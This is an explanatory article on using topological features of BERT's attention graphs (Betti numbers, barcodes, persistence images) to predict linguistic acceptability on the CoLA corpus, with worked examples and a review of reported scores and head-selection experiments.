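# Topological features of attention and linguistic acceptability judgments

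## Acceptability judgments, attention graphs and persistent homology

An acceptability judgment is a speaker's or linguist's verdict on whether a sentence sounds well formed. English speakers accept "What did Betsy paint a picture of?" and reject "*What was a picture of painted by Betsy?", usually without being able to name the rule that the second sentence breaks. Linguists mark unacceptable sentences with a star. For about sixty years, such contrasts have been the main evidence in generative linguistics, the tradition Noam Chomsky founded.

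Language models can also be tested on acceptability judgments. BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, turns a sentence into numerical vectors, and a classifier on top of it can learn to sort acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. A small line of research looks for information about acceptability in BERT's attention weights, which measure how much each word draws on each other word. BERT computes many tables of these weights as it processes a sentence. Researchers can read each table as a graph, with words as points and weights as links. Topological data analysis (TDA) provides tools for measuring how many separate pieces and loops the graph has, and how weak a link one has to include before the pieces join. *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (Kushnareva, Cherniavskii et al., 2021) first applied these tools to attention, to tell machine-written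 text from human text, and other studies soon applied the method to acceptability. If a classifier can predict acceptability from such features, the attention graphs contain information about it, but whether BERT relies on that information when it judges a sentence is harder to determine.

### Acceptability and the CoLA corpus

Acceptability is close to grammaticality but not the same. *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018) follows the usual convention, under which a grammatical formalism determines whether a sentence is grammatical, while native speakers' introspection determines whether it is acceptable. Grammaticality is therefore a theory's prediction about acceptability data. Chomsky (1957) held that a good grammar should generate all the strings that speakers accept and no others. Most grammars of English, however, generate "The rat the cat the dog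 chased bit died", which most people who hear it think has something wrong with it.

Nearly all the English experiments use the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), which Warstadt and colleagues built. It has 10,657 sentences from 23 linguistics publications, including several syntax textbooks, a reference work on English verbs and an influential 1967 dissertation on the places in a sentence that a question word cannot move out of. Linguists normally illustrate a point of grammar with an acceptable sentence next to an unacceptable one marked with a star, and CoLA's labels follow the original author's judgment wherever possible. About 70% of the sentences are labeled acceptable.

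The bad sentences are unacceptable for different reasons. "Maryann should leaving" has the wrong verb form, and "Kim persuaded it to rain" gives "persuaded" an object that cannot be persuaded. Warstadt and colleagues left out examples that are wrong only because they cannot have an intended meaning, such as "He loves John" where "he" is supposed to be John. They also left out sentences that only break prescriptive rules, such as the rule against ending a sentence with a preposition, sentences with invented words, and sentences that are odd only because of facts about the world. The remaining bad sentences tend to closely resemble an acceptable sentence and to fail for a single identifiable reason.

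Some of the labels are disputable. Five doctoral students in linguistics, all native speakers, judged 200 of the sentences. On average, they agreed with the printed label 86.1% of the time and with the group's collective verdict 93% of the time. Warstadt and colleagues attribute one or two points of the disagreement with the printed labels to errors in scanning the source texts, and the rest to missing context and differences of dialect. A classifier that scored close to 100% would therefore have learned something about the sources as well as about English.

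CoLA has five parts. The training and in-domain parts draw their sentences from the same 17 of the 23 sources. The out-of-domain parts draw on the other six, which lets researchers check whether a classifier has learned more than the favourite topics of particular authors.

| Part of CoLA | Sentences | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 8,551 | public |
| In-domain development | 527 | public |
| Out-of-domain development | 516 | public |
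| In-domain test | 530 | hidden |
| Out-of-domain test | 533 | hidden |

To get a score on CoLA's 1,063 hidden test sentences, a researcher has to submit predictions to a competition site. CoLA is also one of the nine tasks in the benchmark suite that *GLUE* (2018) introduced, where a single score covers both test parts. Most of the topological studies use the two public development parts instead, and some label one of these "test". Proskurina, Piontkovskaya and Artemova (2023), in *Can BERT eat RuCoLA?*, list the 516 out-of-domain development sentences as "Test" in their table of corpus sizes. Cherniavskii, Tulchinskii and colleagues (2022), in *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, report scores on the same 516 sentences in a column labelled "OODD / Test", where OODD stands for out-of-domain development. AlMarri (2026), in *Zero-Dimensional Attention Topology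 for Linguistic Acceptability*, warns that a source file named test.csv holds these sentences and not the hidden set. By contrast, the CoLA "test set" in Kostenok, Cherniavskii and Zaytsev (2023), *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformers' Predictions via Topological Analysis of the Attention Matrices*, has 527 sentences, which is the size of the in-domain development part.

*Betti numbers of attention graphs is all you really need* (Kushnareva, Piontkovski and Piontkovskaya, 2022) reports some genuine test scores, as do Proskurina and colleagues in an appendix. The distinction between test and development scores matters because public labels allow tuning. Proskurina and colleagues chose their classifiers' settings to maximise the score on the in-domain development part, so their scores on that part will be somewhat inflated.

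### Why accuracy is not enough

Because about seven in ten sentences are acceptable, a program that answers "acceptable" every time gets fairly high accuracy. AlMarri calculated this accuracy on the development sets after removing duplicates and sentences with conflicting labels. It was 69.3% in domain (361 of 521 sentences) and 68.2% out of domain (339 of 497).

The studies therefore report the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. Take "acceptable" as the positive class. TP and TN are then the numbers of acceptable and unacceptable sentences that the classifier gets right, FP is the number of bad sentences it accepts, and FN the number of good sentences it rejects. The formula is

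MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

This is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the labels, both coded as 0 or 1. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a classifier whose predictions are independent of the labels scores 0 on average, however imbalanced the classes are.

A program that labels every sentence acceptable has TN = 0 and FN = 0. Both products in the numerator and the factor (TN + FN) in the denominator are then 0, so the score is 0 divided by 0. By convention it is set to 0, which is sensible because a constant answer cannot vary with the correct labels.

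Accuracy and MCC can differ widely for the same classifier. Suppose a classifier accepts 325 of the 361 acceptable sentences in AlMarri's in-domain set and rejects 80 of the 160 unacceptable ones. Its accuracy is 77.7%, only eight points higher than if it accepted every sentence, and its MCC is 0.44. For comparison, the five doctoral students averaged an MCC of 0.697 against the CoLA labels.

### Attention heads and their maps

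BERT splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It adds a classification token, CLS, at the start and a separator token, SEP, at the end. Each token gets a vector, which a stack of layers revises in turn. The base version has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, for a total of 144 heads. A label such as [8; 0] identifies a head by its layer and its position in that layer, both counted from 0.

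A head revises each token's vector by mixing in information from the other tokens. It multiplies each vector by two trained matrices to get a "query" and a "key" for that token. For each token i, it takes the dot product of i's query with every token j's key and divides by a constant. The softmax function then turns this row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head also multiplies each token's vector by a third trained matrix, and the weighted average of the results is token i's new vector. *The Topological BERT* (Perez and Reinauer, 2022) describes the weight in row i and column j as the attention given to token j when the head computes the new representation of token i.

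The head's attention map for a sentence of n tokens is the table of these weights, with n rows and n columns. Here is an invented map for the sentence "Birds sing", which has four tokens, including two that BERT adds.

| Row draws on column | CLS | Birds | sing | SEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Birds | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| sing | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| SEP | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

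Each row sums to 1, but the columns need not. The table is not symmetric, because the attention weight from "Birds" to "sing" is 0.7, while the weight from "sing" to "Birds" is only 0.1.

### From map to graph

The graph has one vertex per token. The attention map gives each pair of tokens two weights, one for each direction, and Cherniavskii and colleagues use the larger as the edge weight. The edge between "Birds" and "sing" gets 0.7, the one between "sing" and SEP gets 0.6, and the one between CLS and "Birds" gets 0.5. Two tokens are therefore linked if either attends to the other, which is also how Kushnareva and colleagues defined their undirected graphs in 2021. Perez and Reinauer also tried the smaller weight, the mean and the product, and AlMarri uses the mean.

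The standard software for the next step takes distances as input, so each weight w becomes a distance 1 − w. A strong link of 0.7, for example, becomes a short distance of 0.3. Each token's distance to itself is 0, so the undirected graph omits the diagonal of the attention map, which records how much each token attends to itself.

For "Birds sing" the six distances are:

| Pair of tokens | Larger weight | Distance |
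|---|---|---|
| Birds, sing | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| sing, SEP | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| CLS, Birds | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| CLS, SEP | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| CLS, sing | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Birds, SEP | 0.1 | 0.9 |

### Moving the threshold

If we keep only the edges that are strong enough, the result depends on the cut-off, and nothing in the attention map singles out a correct one. Persistent homology therefore uses every cut-off in turn. It starts with the tokens and no edges, then raises the permitted distance from 0 to 1, adding each edge when the permitted distance reaches that edge's own. The resulting nested series of graphs is called a filtration. Some papers instead start from the full graph and raise a threshold on attention weight, so that edges drop out. This gives the same graphs in reverse order, because "distance at most 0.4" and "attention at least 0.6" pick out the same edges.

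A new edge either joins two separate pieces of the graph, which reduces the number of pieces by one, or connects two points that were already linked by another route, which closes a loop.

In the example, every token starts as a separate piece. At distance 0.3 "Birds" and "sing" join, leaving three pieces. SEP joins them at 0.4 and CLS at 0.5, which leaves the graph in one piece. The next edge, between CLS and SEP at 0.6, connects two tokens that are already in the same piece, so it closes a ring through all four tokens.

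Topologists call the number of pieces β0 and the number of independent loops β1. These are the first two Betti numbers, and for a graph they are the only ones that can differ from zero. They obey a simple rule:

β1 = edges − vertices + β0

Kushnareva and colleagues and later studies evaluate such counts at a handful of fixed thresholds. For "Birds sing" three of them give:

| Attention at least | Distance at most | Edges | β0 | β1 |
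|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 6 | 1 | 3 |

In the last row every possible edge is present, and 6 − 4 + 1 = 3.

### Bars and the spanning tree

A barcode records the same process without requiring a choice of thresholds. Each piece and each loop gets a bar, which runs from the distance at which it appears to the distance at which it disappears. All the pieces appear at 0, and when two of them merge, one bar ends. The last piece's bar never ends, and the studies leave it out, so n tokens yield n − 1 finite bars. "Birds sing" has three, of lengths 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5.

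These three numbers can also be described without topology. A spanning tree of a graph is a set of edges that connects all the vertices without any loops, and a minimum spanning tree is one with the smallest total length. Kruskal's algorithm, from 1956, finds it by going through the edges from shortest to longest and keeping an edge only if it joins two separate pieces. A bar ends under exactly the same condition. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) gives the short proof that after each edge, the algorithm's partial tree and the filtration's graph have the same pieces, so the same edges merge pieces in both. The lengths of the component bars are therefore the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree.

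Two summaries of these bars recur throughout the literature. H0S is their sum, and H0M is their mean. (The H0 stands for homology in dimension zero, which is the formal name for the study of connected pieces.)

- H0S = 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.2
- H0M = 1.2 / 3 = 0.4

The same tree is the *maximum* spanning tree of the attention graph under the original weights, and H0M equals 1 minus its mean weight. Here the tree's weights are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, so H0M is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. H0S equals n − 1 minus the tree's total weight, which here is 3 − 1.8 = 1.2. For texts of 128 tokens, Kushnareva and colleagues give H0S as 128 minus the total weight, which amounts to counting the never-ending bar as having length 1.

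A low H0M therefore means that a few strong links are enough to connect all the tokens in the sentence. If every token in the example attended equally to all four, each weight would be 0.25, each bar would have length 0.75, and H0M would rise from 0.4 to 0.75. H0S also grows with sentence length, because longer sentences have more bars. Taking the mean removes most of this effect, but when attention is even over n tokens, every bar has length 1 − 1/n, which still increases with n.

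The shape of the spanning tree varies from head to head. Cherniavskii and colleagues ran the unacceptable sentence "There is snowing today." through BERT and compared two heads. In head [1; 11], each token attends mainly to the next one, and the tree is a chain. In head [9; 9], the tokens attend mainly to SEP, and the tree is a star with SEP at its centre. A chain and a star with the same edge lengths have identical component bars, so the sum and mean of the bar lengths do not distinguish them.

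The studies count loops in two ways. In a plain graph, a loop never disappears once it has formed, so β1 can only rise as edges are added. Ripser++, the program that Kushnareva and colleagues and Cherniavskii and colleagues use to compute barcodes, also fills in every triangle as soon as its three sides are present, and a filled loop no longer counts as a hole. The ring in "Birds sing" appears at distance 0.6. At 0.8, the edge between CLS and "sing" splits it into two triangles, which Ripser++ fills immediately, so the ring's bar has length 0.2. The plain graph at 0.8 has β1 = 2. Component bars are the same either way.

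### The three families of features

Kushnareva and colleagues sorted their features into three families in 2021, and the acceptability studies took over the scheme with small changes.

**Graph counts at fixed thresholds** include β0 and β1 of the undirected graph, as in the table above. They also include the numbers of edges, simple directed cycles, and strongly connected components in the directed graph, where an edge from one token to another does not imply an edge back. A strongly connected component is a group of tokens in which every token can be reached from every other by following the arrows. The directed counts keep some of the information that the undirected graph loses.

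**Barcode statistics** include H0S, H0M, the variance of the bar lengths, the number of bars that begin or end above or below some threshold, and the beginning or end of the longest finite bar. They also include the barcode's entropy, which is the sum of −p log p over all bars, where p is a bar's share of the total length. The bars of "Birds sing" have shares of 0.25, 0.33 and 0.42 and an entropy of 1.08, just under the maximum of 1.10 that three equal bars would give.

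The first two families overlap a good deal. At any threshold, β0 equals one plus the number of finite component bars longer than the permitted distance, so β0 at a few thresholds gives a coarse summary of the barcode.

**Distances to fixed patterns.** In 2019 Kevin Clark and colleagues had shown that many BERT heads follow one of a few simple habits whatever the sentence is. Kushnareva and colleagues wrote five of these down as tables of zeros and ones: attention to the previous token, to the next token, to CLS, to SEP, and to punctuation. Cherniavskii and colleagues add attention to the current token, which restores the diagonal that the distance graph drops. The feature is the distance between the head's actual map A and the ideal pattern P:

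d = ‖A − P‖ / √(‖A‖² + ‖P‖²)

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. The result lies between 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap at all. The invented map above leans toward the next token, and its distance to that pattern is 0.47. To the previous-token pattern it is 0.93.

Unlike the component and loop counts, these pattern distances depend on the positions of the tokens, since "next token" is defined only when the tokens have an order. Relabeling the tokens in a graph leaves every Betti number and every bar unchanged. Kushnareva, Piontkovski and Piontkovskaya stress that their classifier, which uses only β0 and β1, has no information about the order of the tokens or about which token a weight belongs to.

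Each feature can be computed for each of the 144 heads, so two Betti numbers at six thresholds already give 1,728 values for one sentence. The usual last step is logistic regression on these values alone. This classifier multiplies each value by a learned coefficient, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability that the sentence is acceptable.

The features were first used to detect machine-generated text, and the results gave some reason to expect that they would suit grammar. Using all three families together, Kushnareva and colleagues distinguished human web texts from texts by the small version of the language model GPT-2 with 87.7% accuracy, against 88.7% for a fully trained BERT. The sum of the component bars alone gave 82%. Human texts tended to have smaller sums, which means that BERT's attention on them was more concentrated along the spanning tree. The study also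 found that sentence length and the depth of the syntax tree could be recovered from the features of some heads, while most properties to do with meaning were much harder to recover from the features than from the heads' own outputs. The features therefore seemed more likely to help with sentences that fail on word order or agreement than with sentences like "Kim persuaded it to rain", where the fault has to do with meaning.

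### Frozen and fine-tuned models

All of these features depend on whether the BERT model that produced the attention maps was frozen or fine-tuned. A frozen model keeps its weights from pretraining, which used large amounts of ordinary text without acceptability labels. A fine-tuned model is trained further on labelled acceptability data. This training changes the matrices that produce the queries and keys, so the same sentence gives different attention maps before and after fine-tuning.

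If features from a frozen model predict acceptability, pretraining alone has left information about acceptability in the attention weights, since the researcher uses the labels only to fit the logistic regression. Fine-tuning also uses the labels, so a good score from a fine-tuned model may reflect what the model learned about CoLA in particular.

The comparison also needs a fair baseline for each kind of model. For a fine-tuned model, the natural baseline is the model's own predictions. A frozen model does not predict acceptability, so Cherniavskii and colleagues train a single linear layer on BERT's summary vector for the sentence. On the in-domain development set, this baseline classifies 69.6% of the English sentences correctly, with an MCC of 0.037. It does little more than label every sentence acceptable, so a large gain over it is easier to achieve than a small gain over a fine-tuned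 model. The multilingual experiments and the work on the Russian corpus RuCoLA both report results for frozen and fine-tuned models side by side. The experiments on minimal pairs, where a method only has to choose the better of two nearly identical sentences, use frozen models throughout.

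## Component counts, persistence images and small sets of heads on English CoLA

Two early studies tested how little of the attention graphs a CoLA classifier can work with. Both fine-tuned BERT on CoLA, then trained a second classifier on its attention graphs alone. In *Betti numbers of attention graphs is all you really need*, Kushnareva and colleagues gave the second classifier only counts of components and loops. Perez and Reinauer gave theirs whole barcodes, redrawn as small images. Each team then repeated the experiment with fewer and fewer heads. Both papers are dated 2022, but the one on Betti numbers is older, since Perez and Reinauer cite it as an anonymous submission to a 2020 workshop.

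### Two counts at six thresholds

Kushnareva and colleagues compute their features for a sentence as follows:

1. Run the sentence through the fine-tuned BERT and take the attention map of each head.
2. For each of six thresholds, keep the entries of the map that are at least as large as the threshold.
3. Ignore the weights and directions of the surviving entries.
4. Count the components (β0) and the independent loops (β1) of the resulting graph.

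Logistic regression then learns to predict the label from the 1,728 numbers that the 144 heads give for each sentence.

Subtracting β0 from β1 gives the number of edges minus the number of tokens. A linear classifier can do this subtraction, so it can use the number of strong links each head produces as well as their connectivity. Kushnareva and colleagues did not test edge counts alone, so their scores do not show how much the arrangement of the links contributes.

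### What six thresholds keep of the barcode

Betti numbers do not normally determine a barcode. If one bar runs from 0 to 2 and another from 1 to 3, the number of open bars is one, then two, then one. Bars from 0 to 3 and from 1 to 2 give the same counts.

Graphs avoid this ambiguity because only one end of each bar can vary. Every component bar starts at 0, and every loop bar in a plain graph lasts to the end of the filtration. A component bar ends whenever β0 drops by one, and a loop bar begins whenever β1 rises by one. In the "Birds sing" example, β0 drops at distances 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and β1 rises at 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, so these six distances determine the whole barcode.

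They are also the six edge lengths of the graph. Songdechakraiwut and Chung (2020), in *Topological Learning for Brain Networks*, state the general result that in a complete graph with distinct weights, every edge weight belongs to either the component barcode or the loop barcode, but not both. With n tokens, the n − 1 edges of the spanning tree supply the component bars, and the other (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 edges the loop bars. CoLA sentences average about 11 tokens, which gives 55 edges per head, 10 in the tree and 45 outside it. The complete barcode of an attention graph is therefore a sorted list of its edge weights, divided into tree and non-tree edges, with no record of which tokens each edge connects.

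Six thresholds sample this list coarsely. If we compute β0 for "Birds sing" only at the permitted distances 0.45, 0.75 and 0.90, we get 2, 1 and 1, so two bars are no longer than 0.45 and the third ends between 0.45 and 0.75. Bars of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 would give the same three values as the true 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Kushnareva and colleagues do not list their six thresholds, and they leave other choices to future work.

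### Scores with all heads and with a few

Kushnareva and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each head's 12 numbers, ranked the heads by MCC on the training set, and kept the top 12, 3 or 1.

| Classifier | Numbers per sentence | Development MCC | Development accuracy | Hidden test MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | – | 0.559 | 82.0% | 0.492 |
| Counts, 144 heads | 1,728 | 0.549 | 81.1% | 0.508 |
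| Counts, 12 heads | 144 | 0.532 | 80.7% | 0.463 |
| Counts, 3 heads | 36 | 0.452 | 77.1% | 0.456 |
| Counts, 1 head | 12 | 0.427 | 76.4% | 0.385 |

On the development set, which here combines both public parts, logistic regression on the counts from all heads classifies about nine fewer of the 1,043 sentences correctly than BERT does. Kushnareva and colleagues also tuned the regression on this set, so its development scores are probably slightly inflated.

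On the hidden test set, the counts score 0.016 higher. Kushnareva and colleagues suggest that the counts may hold more general information than BERT's output vector, though they call this a "daring statement". The baseline is also rather weak, since *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced the model, reports 0.521 for the base version on the same test set, which is higher than either score in the table.

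They also conclude that the counts can solve the task with fewer dimensions than BERT's output vector, which has 768. This is not true of the full set of 1,728 counts. It is true of the versions that use 12 heads or fewer, but all of those score below BERT on CoLA.

Going from 12 heads to 3 lowers the score by 0.080 on the development set but only 0.007 on the test set. The ranking scores each head in isolation, so the three best heads could all carry the same information. It carries over to new sentences, since heads that scored well on the training set also tended to score well on the development set. But when Kushnareva and colleagues ran the same experiment on film reviews and spam messages, a head that was useful for one task was often much less useful for another.

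### Persistence images

Perez and Reinauer wanted to give a neural network the whole barcode, but longer sentences have more bars, and a network usually needs inputs of a fixed size. Adams, Chepushtanova and colleagues (2015) addressed this problem in *Persistence Images* by defining the persistence image, which converts any barcode into a grid of pixels.

Each bar first becomes a point in the plane, with its start as one coordinate and its end as the other. A small Gaussian bump replaces each point, scaled by a weight that the researcher chooses. The bumps add up to a surface, and the value of each pixel is the volume under the surface within that pixel's cell:

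pixel(R) = ∫_R Σ w(u) φ_u(z) dz

Here R is the cell, the sum runs over the points u of the barcode, w(u) is the weight of u, and φ_u is a Gaussian centred on u.

For a plain attention graph, these images are almost one-dimensional. All component bars start at 0, so Perez and Reinauer draw them on a narrow strip, 50 pixels long and 5 wide. Loop bars never end, so they set every loop's end point to 1 and draw a second strip showing where the loops begin. "Birds sing" would give one strip with bumps at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and another with bumps at 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9.

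Each strip is in effect a smoothed histogram of edge lengths, one for the edges in the spanning tree and one for the rest. The Betti numbers that Kushnareva and colleagues used are running totals of the same histograms. The classifiers in the two studies therefore receive much the same information, at 50 positions for the strips and six for the Betti numbers.

Adams and colleagues proved that a small change in a barcode causes only a small change in its persistence image if a bar's weight shrinks to zero as its length does. Otherwise, a small change could create a very short bar that adds a full-sized bump to the image. Perez and Reinauer give all component bars the same weight, which breaks this condition but should do little harm, because a sentence of n tokens always has n − 1 component bars. Equal weights make the images of longer sentences brighter overall, so the images also record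 sentence length. For loops, Perez and Reinauer reduce the weight steadily from distance 0.8 onward, where the weakest links close loops.

### Three filtrations

Perez and Reinauer compared three ways of building up the graph:

- **Ordinary** adds only edges.
- **MultiDim** also fills in each completed triangle, as the program Ripser++ does.
- **Directed** keeps the two directions of attention as separate edges, and fills a triangle only if its edges do not run around in a circle.

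Lütgehetmann, Govc and colleagues (2019), in *Computing persistent homology of directed flag complexes*, define a filled directed triangle as three points in some order, with an edge from each point to every later one. Edges from a to b, b to c and a to c meet this definition, but a cycle from a to b to c and back to a does not, because in any ordering of the points at least one edge runs from a later point to an earlier one.

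"Birds sing" has one triangle of each kind. At distance 0.8, CLS attends to both "Birds" and "sing", and "Birds" attends to "sing", so both MultiDim and Directed fill this triangle. In the other triangle, attention runs in a circle from CLS to "sing" to SEP and back to CLS. MultiDim fills this one at 0.8 too, so no hole remains, but Directed leaves it open until 0.9, when the weak edges in the opposite directions appear.

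A filtration that contains triangles can also contain cavities, which are hollow spaces enclosed by triangles. MultiDim and Directed therefore produce three images per head, for components, loops and cavities. That makes 432 images per sentence, compared with 288 for Ordinary.

### Scores, fine-tuning and cost

The classifier was a convolutional network, a type of neural network commonly used for images. Perez and Reinauer tried 500 configurations to choose its design. They fine-tuned BERT for 4, 10 or 20 epochs (passes through the training data) and computed every score five times on the 1,043 development sentences. The table gives the MCC for each filtration and each way of merging a token pair's two attention weights into one.

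| Classifier | 4 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.518 | 0.561 | 0.591 |
| Ordinary, maximum | 0.539 | 0.585 | 0.591 |
| Ordinary, minimum | 0.548 | 0.579 | 0.579 |
| Ordinary, mean | 0.546 | 0.586 | 0.595 |
| Ordinary, product | 0.524 | 0.552 | 0.576 |
| MultiDim, maximum | 0.552 | 0.591 | 0.593 |
| Directed | 0.532 | 0.577 | 0.583 |

After 4 epochs, every topological classifier beats BERT, by up to 0.034. After 20 epochs, the best one leads by 0.004 and three score below BERT. BERT's own score rises by 0.073 between 4 and 20 epochs, so the advantage that Perez and Reinauer report comes mostly from comparing against a BERT that was still improving. A plausible explanation is that the attention maps already separate good from bad sentences after 4 epochs, while the output layer, which starts from random values, still needs more training. Perez and Reinauer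 did not test this.

The merging function makes little difference on CoLA, except that the product always scores lowest. Multiplying two weights below 1 gives a smaller number than either, which pushes the distances toward 1 and probably makes them harder to tell apart. The problem was much worse on film reviews, which average 88 tokens and so have smaller attention weights. The network designed for CoLA scored 0.130 on the reviews with the product and 0.776 with the maximum after 4 epochs.

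Merging also discards information about direction, as AlMarri later proved for the mean. The Directed filtration keeps this information but does no better than Ordinary. Perez and Reinauer suspect this is because the software for directed graphs produced images with differing value ranges, which may have made them hard for the network to compare. Their result is therefore weak evidence that direction is unimportant.

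Computing the barcodes and images makes prediction slow. Classifying a sentence takes about twice as long with Ordinary as with BERT alone, about 20 times as long with MultiDim and about 70 times as long with Directed. MultiDim's advantage of at most 0.013 over Ordinary with the maximum hardly justifies the extra time, and Perez and Reinauer recommend ordinary persistent homology.

### Ranking heads by gradient

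Kushnareva and colleagues ranked heads by how well each one did alone, whereas Perez and Reinauer examined how sensitive the full classifier is to each head. For each sentence, they computed the gradient of the network's output with respect to every pixel, which measures how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. They averaged the absolute values over each image, then over the images from each head, and then over many sentences. If a head has a high average, small changes to its images can easily change the verdict.

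This ranking barely changes with the number of sentences or the merging function. The heads at the top mostly lie in BERT's late layers. Perez and Reinauer connect this with *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which found that fine-tuning changes attention most in the last two layers on six of seven language tasks. Kovaleva and colleagues left CoLA out of the seven because they doubted the method behind its labels.

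Perez and Reinauer then trained new networks on images from the top-ranked heads only. They took the ranking from the model with 4 epochs and the maximum, and applied it to the other models.

| Heads kept | 4 epochs, maximum | 4 epochs, minimum | 4 epochs, mean | 10 epochs, maximum | 20 epochs, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | 0.539 | 0.548 | 0.546 | 0.585 | 0.591 |
| 70 | 0.557 | 0.552 | 0.544 | 0.581 | 0.587 |
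| 50 | 0.557 | 0.545 | 0.551 | 0.580 | 0.590 |
| 30 | 0.582 | 0.548 | 0.548 | 0.584 | 0.578 |
| 10 | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.555 | 0.589 | 0.574 |
| 5 | 0.553 | 0.519 | 0.563 | 0.594 | 0.590 |
| 3 | 0.554 | 0.504 | 0.556 | 0.594 | 0.583 |
| 2 | 0.560 | 0.497 | 0.525 | 0.582 | 0.582 |
| 1 | 0.492 | 0.469 | 0.479 | 0.459 | 0.535 |
| BERT itself | 0.518 | 0.518 | 0.518 | 0.561 | 0.591 |

Ten heads do about as well as 144 in every column. Below ten, the results depend on whether the maximum or the minimum is used. Two heads score well above BERT with the maximum (0.560) but below it with the minimum (0.497). Ranking the heads afresh for the minimum raises the score only to 0.500. The peak of 0.582 for 30 heads does not recur with the minimum or the mean, so it is probably due to chance, given how many scores the table contains.

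With three heads, Perez and Reinauer reached 0.554 on the same sentences where Kushnareva and colleagues got 0.452, despite using a weaker BERT. They used finer summaries of the barcode, a network that can combine features in non-linear ways, and a ranking that takes all heads into account at once. Any of these could explain the difference, and neither study separates their effects.

### How special the top heads are

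Perez and Reinauer also ran the reverse experiment, removing the top heads and keeping the rest. The classifier trained for 4 epochs with the maximum scored 0.533 without the best ten heads and 0.517 without the best 30, against 0.539 with all heads. With 70 heads removed, some runs failed, with an MCC of 0 and an accuracy of 30.9%, which is what a classifier gets by calling every sentence unacceptable. These failures look like training problems rather than a loss of information, because runs with the same heads removed scored 0.540 with the minimum and 0.562 after 10 epochs. The top heads are therefore sufficient for the task but not necessary, and many other heads must carry similar information.

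The experiment removes images from the input of the second classifier, but the other 142 heads still run inside BERT. A head in a late layer computes its attention from vectors that all the earlier layers have revised, so the experiment also does not show that BERT itself could judge sentences with two heads.

In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) removed heads from BERT on nine tasks, including CoLA. They repeatedly switched off the least important tenth of the heads, along with other parts of the network, for as long as the model kept at least 90% of its performance. They repeated this for five fine-tuning runs per task that differed only in their random starting values. Different heads survived in different runs, and agreement between runs was between 0.15 and 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After retraining,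 random selections of the same size mostly performed about as well as the selections that survived pruning. At the start of pruning on CoLA, most heads had low importance scores, so it made little difference which of them were removed first.

The ranking that Perez and Reinauer report is stable across merging functions, but the models with different merging functions all used attention maps from the same fine-tuned BERT. They compared one BERT for each number of epochs and did not repeat the fine-tuning with different random starting values. Prasanna and colleagues found that the important heads change when those values change.

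The ranking also fails to transfer between tasks. On IMDB film reviews, ten heads chosen for CoLA scored 0.413, while ten chosen for IMDB scored 0.779. On SST2, which contains shorter extracts from reviews, five heads chosen for CoLA scored 0.459, while five chosen for SST2 scored 0.789. The two sets of experiments used different network designs, but with all 144 heads their scores differed by at most 0.011 on these tasks.

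### Top heads attend to SEP

To see what the best heads have in common, Perez and Reinauer plotted the attention maps of the top three for ten acceptable and ten unacceptable sentences. In almost all of these maps, the tokens attend mainly to SEP.

Such a map has an especially simple barcode because its spanning tree is a star with SEP at the centre. Each component bar corresponds to one token and ends at the distance where that token joins SEP. The bars end close together if all tokens attend to SEP about equally, and their endpoints spread out if some tokens attend to it much less than others. The barcode therefore gives the classifier a list of how strongly each token is connected to SEP, but doesn't identify the tokens.

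Perez and Reinauer also used gradients to examine how different parts of the images affect the network's verdict. For unacceptable sentences, extra brightness anywhere in the component images moved the output toward "unacceptable". For acceptable sentences, it mostly moved the output toward "acceptable", but a bar ending at a distance between about 0.7 and 0.8 moved it toward "unacceptable". In a star-shaped graph built with the maximum, such a bar corresponds to a token whose link to SEP has a weight between 0.2 and 0.3. Perez and Reinauer do not say which tokens these were, so the finding has no linguistic interpretation yet. Gradients also describe only the effect of small changes to an image the network has already judged, and these come from 20 sentences.

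Attention to SEP is common in BERT. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, found that over half of the frozen model's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to SEP, and they interpret this as a way for a head to do nothing. Kovaleva and colleagues saw the same pattern in the later layers of fine-tuned models. Since the ranking favours late layers, many heads picked at random from those layers would probably show it too. Perez and Reinauer report no comparison with lower-ranked heads from the same layers, which would show whether attention to SEP is related to a head's usefulness.

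### Barcodes and visible attention patterns

Kovaleva and colleagues sorted attention maps by eye into five types. In a vertical map, most tokens attend to a special token such as SEP. In a diagonal map, they attend to their neighbours. The third type mixes these two patterns, and the fourth, called heterogeneous, has no fixed shape. The fifth type, with separate blocks, occurs only when the input contains two sentences. Perez and Reinauer checked whether heads with similar barcodes belong to the same visual type.

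For each sentence, they measured the difference between two heads' barcodes as the smallest total distance that the points of one would have to move to match the other. They then used UMAP to plot the 144 heads on a flat map, with similar barcodes close together. When they coloured the heads by visual type, the colours were scattered evenly over the map for several CoLA sentences. With barcodes of loops, vertical and heterogeneous heads tended to separate, though without a clear boundary.

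This result is expected for component bars, which can be identical for a chain and a star. The visual types depend largely on which tokens receive attention, and the barcode does not record this.

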